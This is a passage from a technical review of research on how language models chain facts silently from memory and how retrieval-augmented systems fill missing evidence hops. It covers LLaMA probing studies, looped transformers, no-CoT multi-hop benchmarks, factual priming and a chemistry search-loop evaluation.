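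Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside the model. They had three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 complete sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, from song to singer, they converted the model's internal values after the song title into probabilities for the next word and recorded the probability of "Stevie". They then swapped in a song by someone else, such as "Thriller", and compared the two probabilities. If the model was identifying the singer, "Stevie" should be more probable with "Superstition".

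To test the second hop, researchers nudged the model's internal values to make "Stevie" more probable. They then checked whether the model's completion became more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", as it should if the model was using the singer's identity to find the mother.

| Test at the best layer | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
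| First hop: the bridge entity becomes more probable | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Second hop: the completion moves towards the one-hop completion | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at the first hop, working out who was meant, but no better at the second, using that information. This would explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink. The percentages count how often a value moved in the expected direction, however slightly, so they are not accuracy scores. Results also varied greatly by subject, with strong evidence of both hops for up to 23% of the 52 question types and almost none for others.

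Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar split in Llama 3. When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the year was right. They suggest that the model sometimes gets the year directly from the film. Their method reads only what the model stores in a form close to its vocabulary, so it could miss a director stored differently.

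A model that goes straight from film to year answers from memory without chaining facts. This affects what an experimenter can conclude from asking about each hop separately, because the model may fail to name the director and still give the right year.

### Why a known fact can be out of reach

Experiments with invented facts rule out such direct routes, because the researchers control everything the model has read about them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from their original training.

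Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also controlled the original training by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. People in the other group appeared only in separate biographies.

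The models then practised two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group. With the best mix of training text, they answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. They never answered more than 2% of those about the second group, although in the baseline they recalled 97% of the single facts. Even for the first group, three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. Their largest model had only 774 million weights, and they leave open whether ordinary text, which often mentions related facts together, gives large models enough practice.

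In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism based on the order in which a model's layers run. They trained an eight-layer model on symbols that stood for entities and relations. The model learned every fact individually, but only some also appeared in two-hop examples. It could combine facts in new ways if the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples, but otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance.

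In this model, the bridge entity was in place by the fifth layer. The lower layers had learned to look up facts, while the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished lookup into an output. For the Cervantes question, this would mean that the model has all the facts it needs in memory but works out "Spain" halfway up, too late to use the layers that can look up Spain's capital.

If that is right, running the same layers again should help, because the second pass can start from "Spain". Zhang and colleagues built a looped model by making the top four layers share the weights of the bottom four, and it handled all the combinations that the original had failed on. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) extends this to much longer chains. Models trained with a fixed number of loops solved chains of up to 15 hops. Models trained with a varying number solved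 longer chains with each added loop and reached 25 hops, the longest tested, after ten loops.

### Recent models that answer without written steps

Large commercial models can now answer some two-hop and three-hop questions without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) The models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose facts with little connection to one another, and question types where always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

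Greenblatt also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they let the model do more computation before it answers.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures could be wrong because Google does not let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed the reasoning by starting the answer for the model, and marked any response that still contained reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores.

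Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual hops correctly, so recall of single facts was not the main obstacle. When allowed to reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly, and more than 95% at every length. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4.

A further comparison suggests that models struggle when one lookup depends on the result of another. Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Neither fact depends on the other. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right with filler, and Opus 4.5 got 86% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. This adds one easy lookup, but the model can't begin it until it has the sum. Gemini's accuracy fell to 36% and Opus 4.5's to 7%.

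GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can chain more facts. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 questions and told the model to give the answer as its first word. One was to name a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a grain. The question identifies the grain only as the one used in a country's national drink, and the country only by its flag. Astra answered this question correctly in all 20 attempts, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5%. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

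Subramani describes Astra as a looped model and suspects that looping explains much of the gain, since each pass gives the model another chance to look up facts. Experiments with small looped models make this plausible. OpenAI attributes the gain to the model being more intelligent overall, and testing two models on 24 hand-written questions cannot determine which explanation is right. The results do show that any fixed limit on silent chaining, such as "three hops", applies only to particular models at a particular time.

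### ImplicitHop

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (October 2026) directly compare remembered facts with supplied ones, which none of the tests above does. They use chains of one to six hops. To build them, they linked popular people, films, companies and other entities from Wikidata through 30 relations that each have a single answer, such as director, founder or father. A two-hop question asks, for example, when the director of *Jaws* was born. They removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two non-neighbouring entities, or in which a later entity's name appears inside an earlier entity's name, as with a company named after its founder. They kept 200 chains of each length.

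Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Nvidia (Nemotron) answered the questions with written reasoning turned off. Detkov and colleagues varied where the facts were:

| Condition | What the prompt contains | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The chain's facts with invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains | The prompt |
| Memory only | The question | Memory |
| Both | The chain's facts with real names, mixed with 16 real decoy chains | The prompt, memory or a mixture |

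In the memory condition, each model first answered a separate question about every hop, and was then tested only on chains whose facts it knew. This left fewer than 200 questions at some chain lengths, but it ruled out ignorance of a fact as the cause of a wrong answer.

At two hops, all three models scored 100% from the prompt but only 37% to 64% from memory. At three hops, they still scored at least 94% from the prompt. At four hops, Kimi scored 81% from the prompt, but no model scored more than 12% from memory. Kimi had the facts in memory as reliably as in the prompt, but it usually failed to connect them when working from memory.

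Accuracy falls more steeply from two hops to four than it would if models failed at each connection at a constant rate. Two hops need one connection between facts, and four hops need three. If the best model made each connection 64% of the time, it would complete about 26% of four-hop chains ($0.64^3$), more than twice the highest score that any model reached. Greenblatt's results show the same pattern. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions. At a constant rate, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions, close to the 34% observed, and 22% of four-hop questions, where it actually scored at or near chance. Later connections seem to be harder than earlier ones, which would be expected if a model runs out of layers.

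Models that cannot write out their steps are also limited in how far they can chain facts supplied in the prompt. At six hops, scores from the prompt alone ranged from 4% to 29%. Kimi scored highest, while DeepSeek and Nemotron were at chance, which was about 6% because the prompt contained 17 chains with different endings to pick from. Scores from memory alone were 2% to 6%. When the prompt used real names, so that the models could draw on both sources, scores rose to 36–71%.

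That last condition is the closest to ordinary retrieval, but it does not show whether a model used the prompt or its weights, because both supply the same fact at every hop. A model may also switch between the two from one hop to the next.

With both sources, the models solved more six-hop chains than they could have by using either the prompt alone or memory alone for each chain. Even if the chains a model could solve from the prompt and those it could solve from memory did not overlap at all, they would total at most 35% for Kimi and far fewer for the two models that were at chance. All three scored at least 36% with both.

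One possible reason is that the model takes part of the chain from the prompt and part from memory, which would be parametric completion even though the prompt contains every fact. Alternatively, real names may be easier for the model to follow than invented ones, or the model may use remembered facts about the starting person to rule out decoys. Detkov and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by altering one fact at a time in the real-name prompts and checking which answer the model gives.

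### Naming a bridge entity shortens the chain

These results suggest that parametric completion becomes more likely each time a retrieved passage names a bridge entity, because the model has fewer hops left to make from memory. The Cervantes question starts with three hops. Once a passage supplies "Spain", the model only has to recall the capital and its river, which takes two. Once another passage supplies "Madrid", one hop is left. Most models are poor at three silent hops, fair at two and good at one.

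Subramani used a single question to test how far models can chain facts from memory, naming its bridge entities (the intermediate answers) one after another. The full version asks for the longest river through the city where Albert Einstein was born, then for the national capital farthest down that river. It then asks for the inventor the capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number.

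| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra has very probably memorized that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet replacing the description with his name tripled its accuracy. The name probably helped by removing one lookup, not by supplying a missing fact. Naming the Danube as well added only eight points, which could easily be chance with 50 attempts per version. The table covers only one question, whose hops differ in difficulty, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

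Some descriptions add less than a full hop. Greenblatt excluded phrases such as "the 17th US president" because they appear so often in training data beside the name they refer to, in this case "Andrew Johnson", that they work almost like names themselves. "The capital of Spain" may work the same way, so the Cervantes question may be easier than its three hops suggest.

Connecting facts becomes easy when the model can write out the intermediate steps. Once it has written "Spain", it can read the word back much as if a passage had supplied it, so the limit is how well it recalls the individual facts. This applies to many of the retrieval systems described earlier, which let the model write a reasoning step before it searches or answers. Even a full-sentence answer may name a bridge entity before it gets to the final fact.

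Suppose that a model that writes out its steps recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time, and that success on one hop does not affect success on the others. Its chance of completing a three-hop chain is $0.9^3$, or 73%. If a passage confirms one hop, the model has to recall only two, and the chance rises to $0.9^2$, or 81%. If passages confirm two hops, it is 90%. The gain is larger for a model with weaker recall:

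| Recall per hop | No hops confirmed | One confirmed | Two confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| 70% | 34% | 49% | 70% |
| 50% | 13% | 25% | 50% |

These figures hold only if the hops are independent, and real hops often are not. A model that can recall many facts about Spain can probably recall both its capital and the river there, but it may recall neither for a country that rarely appears in its training text. In the extreme case, a model with 90% recall would recall all three facts for 90% of questions and none for the rest. It would answer 90% of questions correctly whether zero, one or two hops were confirmed, so confirming a hop helps most when the model's gaps are scattered across questions.

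This arithmetic doesn't produce the peak at three hops that Lathkar proposes, because each confirmed fact raises the chance of a right answer at any chain length. But a confirmed fact can also increase the number of wrong answers. Suppose a model recalls each fact 90% of the time, abstains when it can't recall the first hop, and guesses when it can't recall a later one. Out of 100 three-hop questions with no hops confirmed, it abstains on 10, answers 73 correctly and gets 17 wrong. If passages confirm the first hop every time, it never abstains, and it answers 81 correctly and gets 19 wrong.

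The model now gives eight more correct answers and two more confident wrong ones, all to questions on which it previously abstained, although it is no more error-prone than before. A model that has not identified the country a question depends on may answer that it is unsure, while one that has recalled "Spain" can go on to answer "the Tagus". An experiment that counts only confident errors would record the extra mistakes and miss the extra correct answers.

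### Recalling related facts first

The arithmetic uses a fixed recall rate of 90%, but what a model has just written can change that rate. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (March 2026) studied this with questions that mostly need only one hop, such as who wrote a certain book. Written reasoning seems to have little to add when there is no chain to work through. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B each question 100 times with reasoning turned on and 100 times with it off, without documents.

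Reasoning raised the chance that at least one attempt was right, sometimes nearly doubling it. This suggests that reasoning helped the model recall facts it had stored but could hardly ever produce directly. The minority of questions that needed several steps gained no more than the simple ones, though they were too few for a precise comparison. Gekhman and colleagues then tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

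One explanation is that the model benefits from extra computation, whatever it writes. Researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, then had it answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. The filler text Greenblatt used, counting from 1 to 300, seems to work in the same way.

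On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of empty text grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and no amount of it helped as much as real reasoning.

The other explanation is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. To test it, the researchers had a language model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts that only restated the question and any that linked the question to the answer. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts and asked the question again with reasoning turned off. As a control, they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length.

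The facts helped much more than the meaningless text. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the list of facts, results on EntityQuestions matched those of full reasoning. For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini wrongly answered Jitari Malla. When it reasoned, it listed all ten kings. When the researchers removed the line with the answer and gave Gemini the other nine, it correctly named Birendra. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

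A list of facts can hint at the answer without stating that it is the answer, so a stricter version of the experiment removed every fact that mentioned it. The list then helped less, but still more than the meaningless text.

In a multi-hop question, a confirmed fact can help both by removing a hop and by priming related facts. "Spain" removes one hop from the Cervantes question and may also make Madrid and the Manzanares easier to recall. This resembles the first half of Lathkar's anchoring account, in which a confirmed fact makes related facts easier to produce, but Gekhman and colleagues checked the answers and found that more of them were right.

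The danger is that the recalled facts may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact using a version of Gemini with web search, then sorted the pieces of reasoning by whether all their facts were correct.

| | Right answers when all recalled facts were correct | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

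Part of this difference must come from the questions, because a model is more likely both to invent facts and to answer wrongly when the subject is obscure. The researchers compared attempts at the same question, using only questions with at least ten attempts containing false facts and ten containing correct ones. They plotted the share of right answers after false facts against the share after correct ones and fitted a line to the points. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that false facts made no difference.

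That effect is much smaller than the table suggests, and some of it may be noise. A share based on as few as ten attempts is imprecise, and imprecise horizontal values flatten a fitted line even when there is no real effect. Gekhman and colleagues also compared reasoning the model had produced itself, so an early misunderstanding of the question could have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

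Choosing only attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would raise expected accuracy slightly, from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. More than half of these gains came from choosing attempts that recalled any facts at all.

In a partly confirmed chain, a false fact can harm the answer more directly than in these single-hop questions, because the next hop starts from it. For example, if a passage confirms that the country is Spain and the model then writes that the capital is Seville, it will name the Guadalquivir as the capital's river even if it remembers rivers perfectly. To measure how often this happens, an experimenter would have to insert a false bridge entity into one copy of the model's reasoning and a true one into another, then compare the answers.

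## When models stop searching in a chemistry test

A model that searches in rounds may stop early if it can fill in the rest of the chain from memory. Astaraki and colleagues recorded when eleven models stopped searching on 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops. On multi-hop questions that they could already answer without evidence, ten of the models kept searching more than 90% of the time, while the eleventh, GPT-5, stopped after its first search on 32% of them. The study shows when models stopped and roughly what they had found by then, but it does not test whether memory supplied the missing steps.

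### The questions and the search loop

To build the test questions in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) had language models extract facts from papers on ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry preprints, and linked the facts in a graph. Each path through the graph became a chain of sub-questions, each based on a different source text, and another model merged the chain into a single question with a short answer. The chains combine basic chemistry with recent findings, so a model may remember the textbook facts and need to look up only the recent ones. Chemists accepted 90% of a random sample of questions from the final version of this process, so about one in ten may still be faulty.

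Each model answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, it had no evidence. In the second, it received every passage that the question was built from, with nothing irrelevant added. In the third, it worked through a search loop:

1. The system searches a chemistry collection using the original question and returns the ten best-matching passages of up to 220 words each. The model cannot skip this first search.
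2. The model reads the passages and writes a partial answer, a short statement of what it has established so far.
3. It then either writes a query for the next missing fact or decides to finalise.
4. If it searches again, it sees ten new passages, up to two of the best passages from each earlier round, and its previous queries and partial answers.
5. After at most five searches, it gives a final answer. The instructions require it to use only the passages and to cite them.

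For the Cervantes question, the first search might find his birthplace. The model would then write that Cervantes was born in Spain and search for the capital of Spain. But the partial answer can just as easily include a fact the model remembered instead of retrieved. If the model recalls that the capital is Madrid, writes that down and searches for the river there, it will find a passage for the last hop without retrieving one that gives the capital.

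Models did not always build on their earlier answers. In 47.2% of cases, GPT-4o's second query contained none of the key chemical names from its first partial answer. This rate fell in later rounds for every model. Astaraki and colleagues think the models were discarding weak first guesses, but turning to another part of the question would produce the same pattern.

### Searching beat having all the right passages

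| Model | No evidence | All the right passages | Search loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven models | 37.2% | 69.1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 39.8% | 73.3% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both released in 2024, answered the same share of questions from memory, but searching raised GPT-4o's score by 25.6 points over being given the right passages and Mistral's by only 2.7. Mistral's gain was small because it solved 13.8% of the questions only with the search loop but missed almost as many that it had answered correctly when given the right passages.

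GPT-4o may have done better in the loop because it could write out its steps. When it was given the right passages, its answers averaged 10 tokens, so it had to connect the facts without writing them out. In the loop it wrote 449 tokens. But Mistral's answers from the same passages averaged 14 tokens, and it scored 16 points higher than GPT-4o, so the lack of written steps didn't hold back every model.

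Comparing the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a better control. When the version with extended reasoning had the right passages, it wrote an average of 715 tokens per question and scored 73.3%. The standard version wrote the same amount in the search loop and scored 84.5%. Reasoning at length over the right passages therefore produced only about a third of the gain that the standard version got from searching.

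Astaraki and colleagues attribute the advantage to receiving evidence in stages. Some of it must have another cause, because models also did well when they searched only once and so received all their evidence together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after one search on some of the questions it had got wrong when given the right passages, and it answered about 79% of these correctly. For GPT-5, the figure was about 64%. These questions were probably easier, because the models chose when to stop.

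The loop also supplied much more text. The right passages for a four-hop question total about 750 tokens, while a model in its fifth round of searching could see 18 passages, or nearly 4,000 words. Some of those passages may have stated the needed facts more clearly. Grading may have helped too. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, graded the answers under instructions to accept a long explanation if it explicitly named the expected substance, and an answer with an explanation has more chances to name it than a two-word answer.

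The 11.8-point average gain is not evidence for or against models filling in missing steps from memory, because they had the same memory to draw on in all three conditions.

### Searching for answers the model already had

Astaraki and colleagues tested whether models would skip the search when they did not need it. For each model, they took the questions of two or more hops that it had answered correctly without evidence, then examined how it handled the same questions in the search loop. The Procedural Compliance Rate (PCR) is the share of these questions for which the model searched a second time. They count a model as non-compliant if it stops after the first search when the passages do not cover every hop.

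The last column of the table covers all the questions, including those the model could not answer unaided.

| Model | Multi-hop questions answered without evidence | Stopped after one search with a hop missing | PCR | Runs with at least one hop never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 390 | 124 | 68.2% | 29.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 254 | 23 | 90.9% | 15.5% |
| GLM 4.6 | 289 | 25 | 91.3% | 15.8% |
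| DeepSeek R1 | 330 | 20 | 93.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 352 | 20 | 94.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 337 | 16 | 95.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 263 | 11 | 95.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral Large | 279 | 8 | 97.1% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 207 | 4 | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 325 | 6 | 98.2% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 305 | 0 | 100% | 8.5% |

GPT-5's 124 early stops are the study's most direct sign of a model relying on memory. When GPT-5 searched again, it found evidence for every hop 89% of the time, about as often as most other models, so poor searching does not explain the early stops.

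However, the count of 124 may be too high. A model can rightly stop after one search if the first ten passages cover the whole chain. Such a run fits none of the three categories behind the PCR: a second search that completed the evidence, a second search that did not, and a single search that left a gap. Yet these categories add up to the full number of questions for every model. Either no model ever found the whole chain in one search, which seems unlikely for GPT-5, or those runs were put in the wrong category. If they are among the 124, GPT-5 relied on memory less often than the table suggests, but if they were counted as compliant, the PCR includes runs with no second search.

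The selection of questions is also a weak test of what a model knows. A model may answer correctly without evidence and still not know every hop, because these questions often describe the answer in enough detail to recognise it. One question asks for a type of compound "characterized by repeating coordination complexes", which nearly defines the expected answer, a coordination polymer. A model could name it without knowing any of the rest of the chain. The dataset includes the sub-questions, so an experimenter could test each hop separately.

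A high PCR shows that a model kept searching, but not that it used what it found. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a perfect score, may have answered from memory and added some of its citations afterward.

### Stopping before the evidence was complete

A second measure covers the questions that each model had failed to answer without evidence. Memory alone was not enough for these, but it could still supply some of the hops. Astaraki and colleagues call a model overconfident if it searched fewer times than the question has hops and its evidence falls short. Evidence falls short if it covers less than 80% of the hops or if passages support less than 60% of the sentences in the model's partial answers. No question has more than four hops, and three out of four is only 75%, so the 80% threshold amounts to requiring all of them.

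Overconfident runs ended in a correct answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 82.7% for runs that stopped at a suitable point. Runs that kept searching after they had enough evidence were correct 81.6% of the time, so the extra searches took time but barely reduced accuracy.

GPT-5, the most overconfident model, stopped after one search about equally often at every chain length, while Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so mostly on questions with one or two hops. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5 relying on its memory. Its lower accuracy after a single search is consistent with that, but GPT-5 could also have misjudged what the retrieved passages contained.

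Overconfidence also rose with chain length in DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast, but part of the rise comes from how overconfidence is defined. An answer to a one-hop question can never count as overconfident, because the first search is compulsory. A model that always searches twice can count as overconfident on three-hop and four-hop questions but not on two-hop ones, even if its evidence is equally thin on all of them. The trend is therefore poor evidence that longer chains lead models to rely on memory.

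The measure can also miss hops that a model fills from memory, which would be the most useful behaviour to detect. A hop counts as covered if its key name appears in a retrieved passage or in the model's own partial answer. If a model recalls that the capital of Spain is Madrid and writes this in its partial answer, the hop counts as covered even though no retrieved passage mentions it. The rule about unsupported sentences may catch some of these cases, but it also flags models that found every hop and then added unsupported remarks. The overconfidence rate therefore counts loose writing as well as missing evidence.

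Park, Cho and Lee (2025) argue in *Stop-RAG* that the confidence signals in existing systems poorly reflect whether another search would help, which would make early stops more of a problem. Lathkar's step-by-step test with GPT-4o did not find the predicted rise in misleading confidence after the first search, but it did not examine when the model chose to stop.

### Right answers with a hop missing

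The strongest hint of parametric completion comes from questions that a model could not answer without evidence. When its searches found information on every hop, the model answered correctly 77.9% of the time on average. When they missed at least one hop, it was still correct 49.2% of the time. The retrieved passages must have helped, because the model had failed without them, but something else had to make up for what the searches missed.

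Models may well be filling in the missing steps from memory. A model might fail a question without search because it doesn't know a recent finding, then answer correctly by looking up that finding and recalling the textbook fact it also needs. Models were still correct 30.6% of the time when their searches missed a step and passages supported fewer than 40% of the sentences in their partial answers.

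Astaraki and colleagues give an example in which they conclude that memory filled the gap. The question was the one about the coordination polymer, and it had three hops:

| Hop | Fact to identify | Found by searching? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordination polymers | Yes |
| 2 | A particular helicene, a spiral-shaped molecule | No |
| 3 | Metal ions | Yes |

The model correctly answered "a coordination polymer", and the paper says it used internal knowledge to get past the missing hop. But the model may not have needed the helicene. The first search returned definitions of coordination polymers, and the question mentions repeating coordination complexes, so the model could have reached the answer by matching the two.

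A missing hop lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 15.8 for GPT-5, but by 41.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that the models that lost less accuracy have stronger parametric knowledge. Yet when answering from memory, Sonnet 4.5 was only 2.5 points more accurate than the standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4.5 may also be more willing to fill a gap, be better at spotting shortcuts, or miss hops that matter less.

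A closed-book test of each missing hop would help to separate these explanations.

It is also unclear which hops the searches missed most. Astaraki and colleagues report gaps particularly at the final hop, but they give no figures for each position, and "final" could mean either end of the chain. Khodadad and colleagues number the chain backwards, so a solver starts with the last sub-question and ends with the first, which gives the answer to the whole question. The coordination polymer example follows this order. In the Cervantes question, hop 3 would be his birthplace and hop 1 the river. If the study uses the same numbering throughout, missing the final hop means missing the fact that a solver needs first. A model that had found the passage containing the answer could then look as if it had completed the chain from memory.

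The labels for individual hops also have weaknesses. A language model assigned them by checking whether any passage mentions a hop's key name or relationship, so a passage about a football match in Madrid could count as evidence that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The labelling instructions even count a name in the tested model's own search query, so a name recalled from memory could hide a gap in the evidence. The labels could also overstate gaps, because a passage might use a synonym that the labelling model fails to recognise, or a faulty question might include an unnecessary hop.

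### When retrieval overturned a correct memory

Retrieved evidence can also lead a model to replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong one. Astaraki and colleagues calculated the share of questions that a model answered correctly without evidence but got wrong in the search loop, which averaged 6.7%. The share was 14.1% for Mistral Large and 11.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, but 3.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

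Claude 3.7 Sonnet had both the lowest loss and a perfect PCR, so a model can search diligently without giving up what it knows. Mistral and Llama also searched diligently, but they fixed on a chemically similar but wrong term in the passages more often than the other models did, in 24.2% and 21.7% of runs respectively. This fits one of three explanations that Astaraki and colleagues propose, that some models defer too readily to retrieved text. They did not test it against the other two, that conflicting passages make a model less certain and that an irrelevant early result misdirects its reasoning.

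Some of the loss would probably occur without any retrieval. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, but firmly knows only 90 of the answers and would get the other 10 right half the time. If it answers all 100 again, still without evidence, it will get about five wrong. That 5% loss is not far below the 6.7% average. Running the closed-book test twice would show how much of the loss comes from retrieval.

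The instruction to answer only from the passages complicates the measure further. If the searches fail to find the answer, a model that follows the instruction should not give an answer from memory, so following the instruction lowers its score.

Retrieval still helped Mistral far more often than it hurt. It corrected a wrong answer on about 47.6% of all 1,186 questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 4.6%.

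For an average of 87.3% of the wrong answers that remained in the loop, the right answer was somewhere in the retrieved text, so most of these errors did not result from missing evidence. One question asked for a field of study, and the expected answer was "uranium chemistry". The model found a passage with that phrase but answered "actinide chemistry", the name of the broader field. Another retrieved passage mentioned "actinide chemists", so the model may have taken the broader term from the text rather than from memory.

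The pattern was weakest for GPT-5. It did not fit 64 of GPT-5's 227 wrong answers, compared with 13 of Mistral's 293. GPT-5 therefore had more errors that might have come from filling a gap, which is consistent with its tendency to stop searching early. But misleading passages could also have caused those 64 errors.

It is even harder to tell whether the correct answers came from memory or from the passages. Sonnet 4.5 answered 40.0% of the questions correctly without evidence and kept 96.6% of those answers when it searched. These make up about 44% of its correct answers in the loop. On those questions, memory and the passages usually lead to the same substance, so the experimenters would have to alter the passages to find out how often Sonnet 4.5 used them.

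## What models do when a needed fact is missing from the evidence

In the chemistry test, a language model judged afterwards which hops the searches had missed, and its labels could be wrong. Other researchers create the gap deliberately by deleting a fact or hiding a name, or have people check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. A model that lacks a fact can recall it, infer it from other facts, search again or abstain. Researchers disagree about which of these responses to reward, and especially about whether to count a correct answer without evidence as a success.

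### Deleting facts that other facts imply

If an experimenter simply removes a passage, abstaining may be the only justified response. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests inference instead. Its benchmark, BRINK, is for systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph such as Wikidata, which stores facts as triples, and it deletes only facts that a system could work out from those that remain. For example, the graph may no longer list Jaxon Bieber as Justin Bieber's brother, but it still lists Jeremy Bieber as Justin's parent and Jaxon as Jeremy's child.

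To find such facts, a program searches the graph for rules in which some conditions $B_1, \dots, B_n$ lead to a conclusion $H$. It scores each rule by its confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{cases where } B_1, \dots, B_n \text{ and } H \text{ are all in the graph}}{\text{cases where } B_1, \dots, B_n \text{ are in the graph}}$$

Zhou and colleagues used only rules with a confidence of at least 0.3. For up to 30 cases of each rule, they deleted the conclusion and left the conditions in place. GPT-4 then wrote a question about each deleted fact. They did this for Family, a small graph of invented families, and for two large graphs of real facts, FB15k-237 and Wikidata5m.

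A threshold of 0.3 is low because it admits rules whose conclusion is missing from the graph in 70% of cases, although some of those conclusions may still be true. In one sample question, person 139 is the father of person 14, person 205 is the uncle of person 14, and the rule concludes that 139 and 205 are brothers. But 205 could instead be the brother of 14's mother. A careful system might abstain here, and BRINK would count that as an error. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the relevant facts and the rule, it found at least 90% of the deleted answers on each graph. This shows that the model can apply the rules, but it doesn't test whether the rules are sound.

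### Numbers in place of names

BRINK replaces each person, place or thing with a random number to keep models from answering from memory, so "Barack Obama" becomes 39. Restoring the real names raised scores on both the complete and the incomplete graphs. Freebase's official codes, such as "/m/02mjmr" for Obama, helped no more than random numbers.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memory. Memory probably explains part of the result, but names are also easier than numbers to match with a question. Testing the models on invented names, which they could read but not recall, would separate the two effects.

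One of the systems they tested, Generate-on-Graph (GoG), is designed to do parametric completion. When a triple is missing from the graph, GoG asks a language model to supply it from memory. The table shows how often GoG gave at least one right answer, and how often it gave the answer whose supporting fact BRINK deletes. The last column is the product of two published scores.

| Graph | Any right answer | The answer whose fact BRINK deletes |
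|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 60% | 58% |
| Family, with deletions | 58% | 16% |
| FB15k-237, complete | 46% | 26% |
| FB15k-237, with deletions | 20% | 5% |

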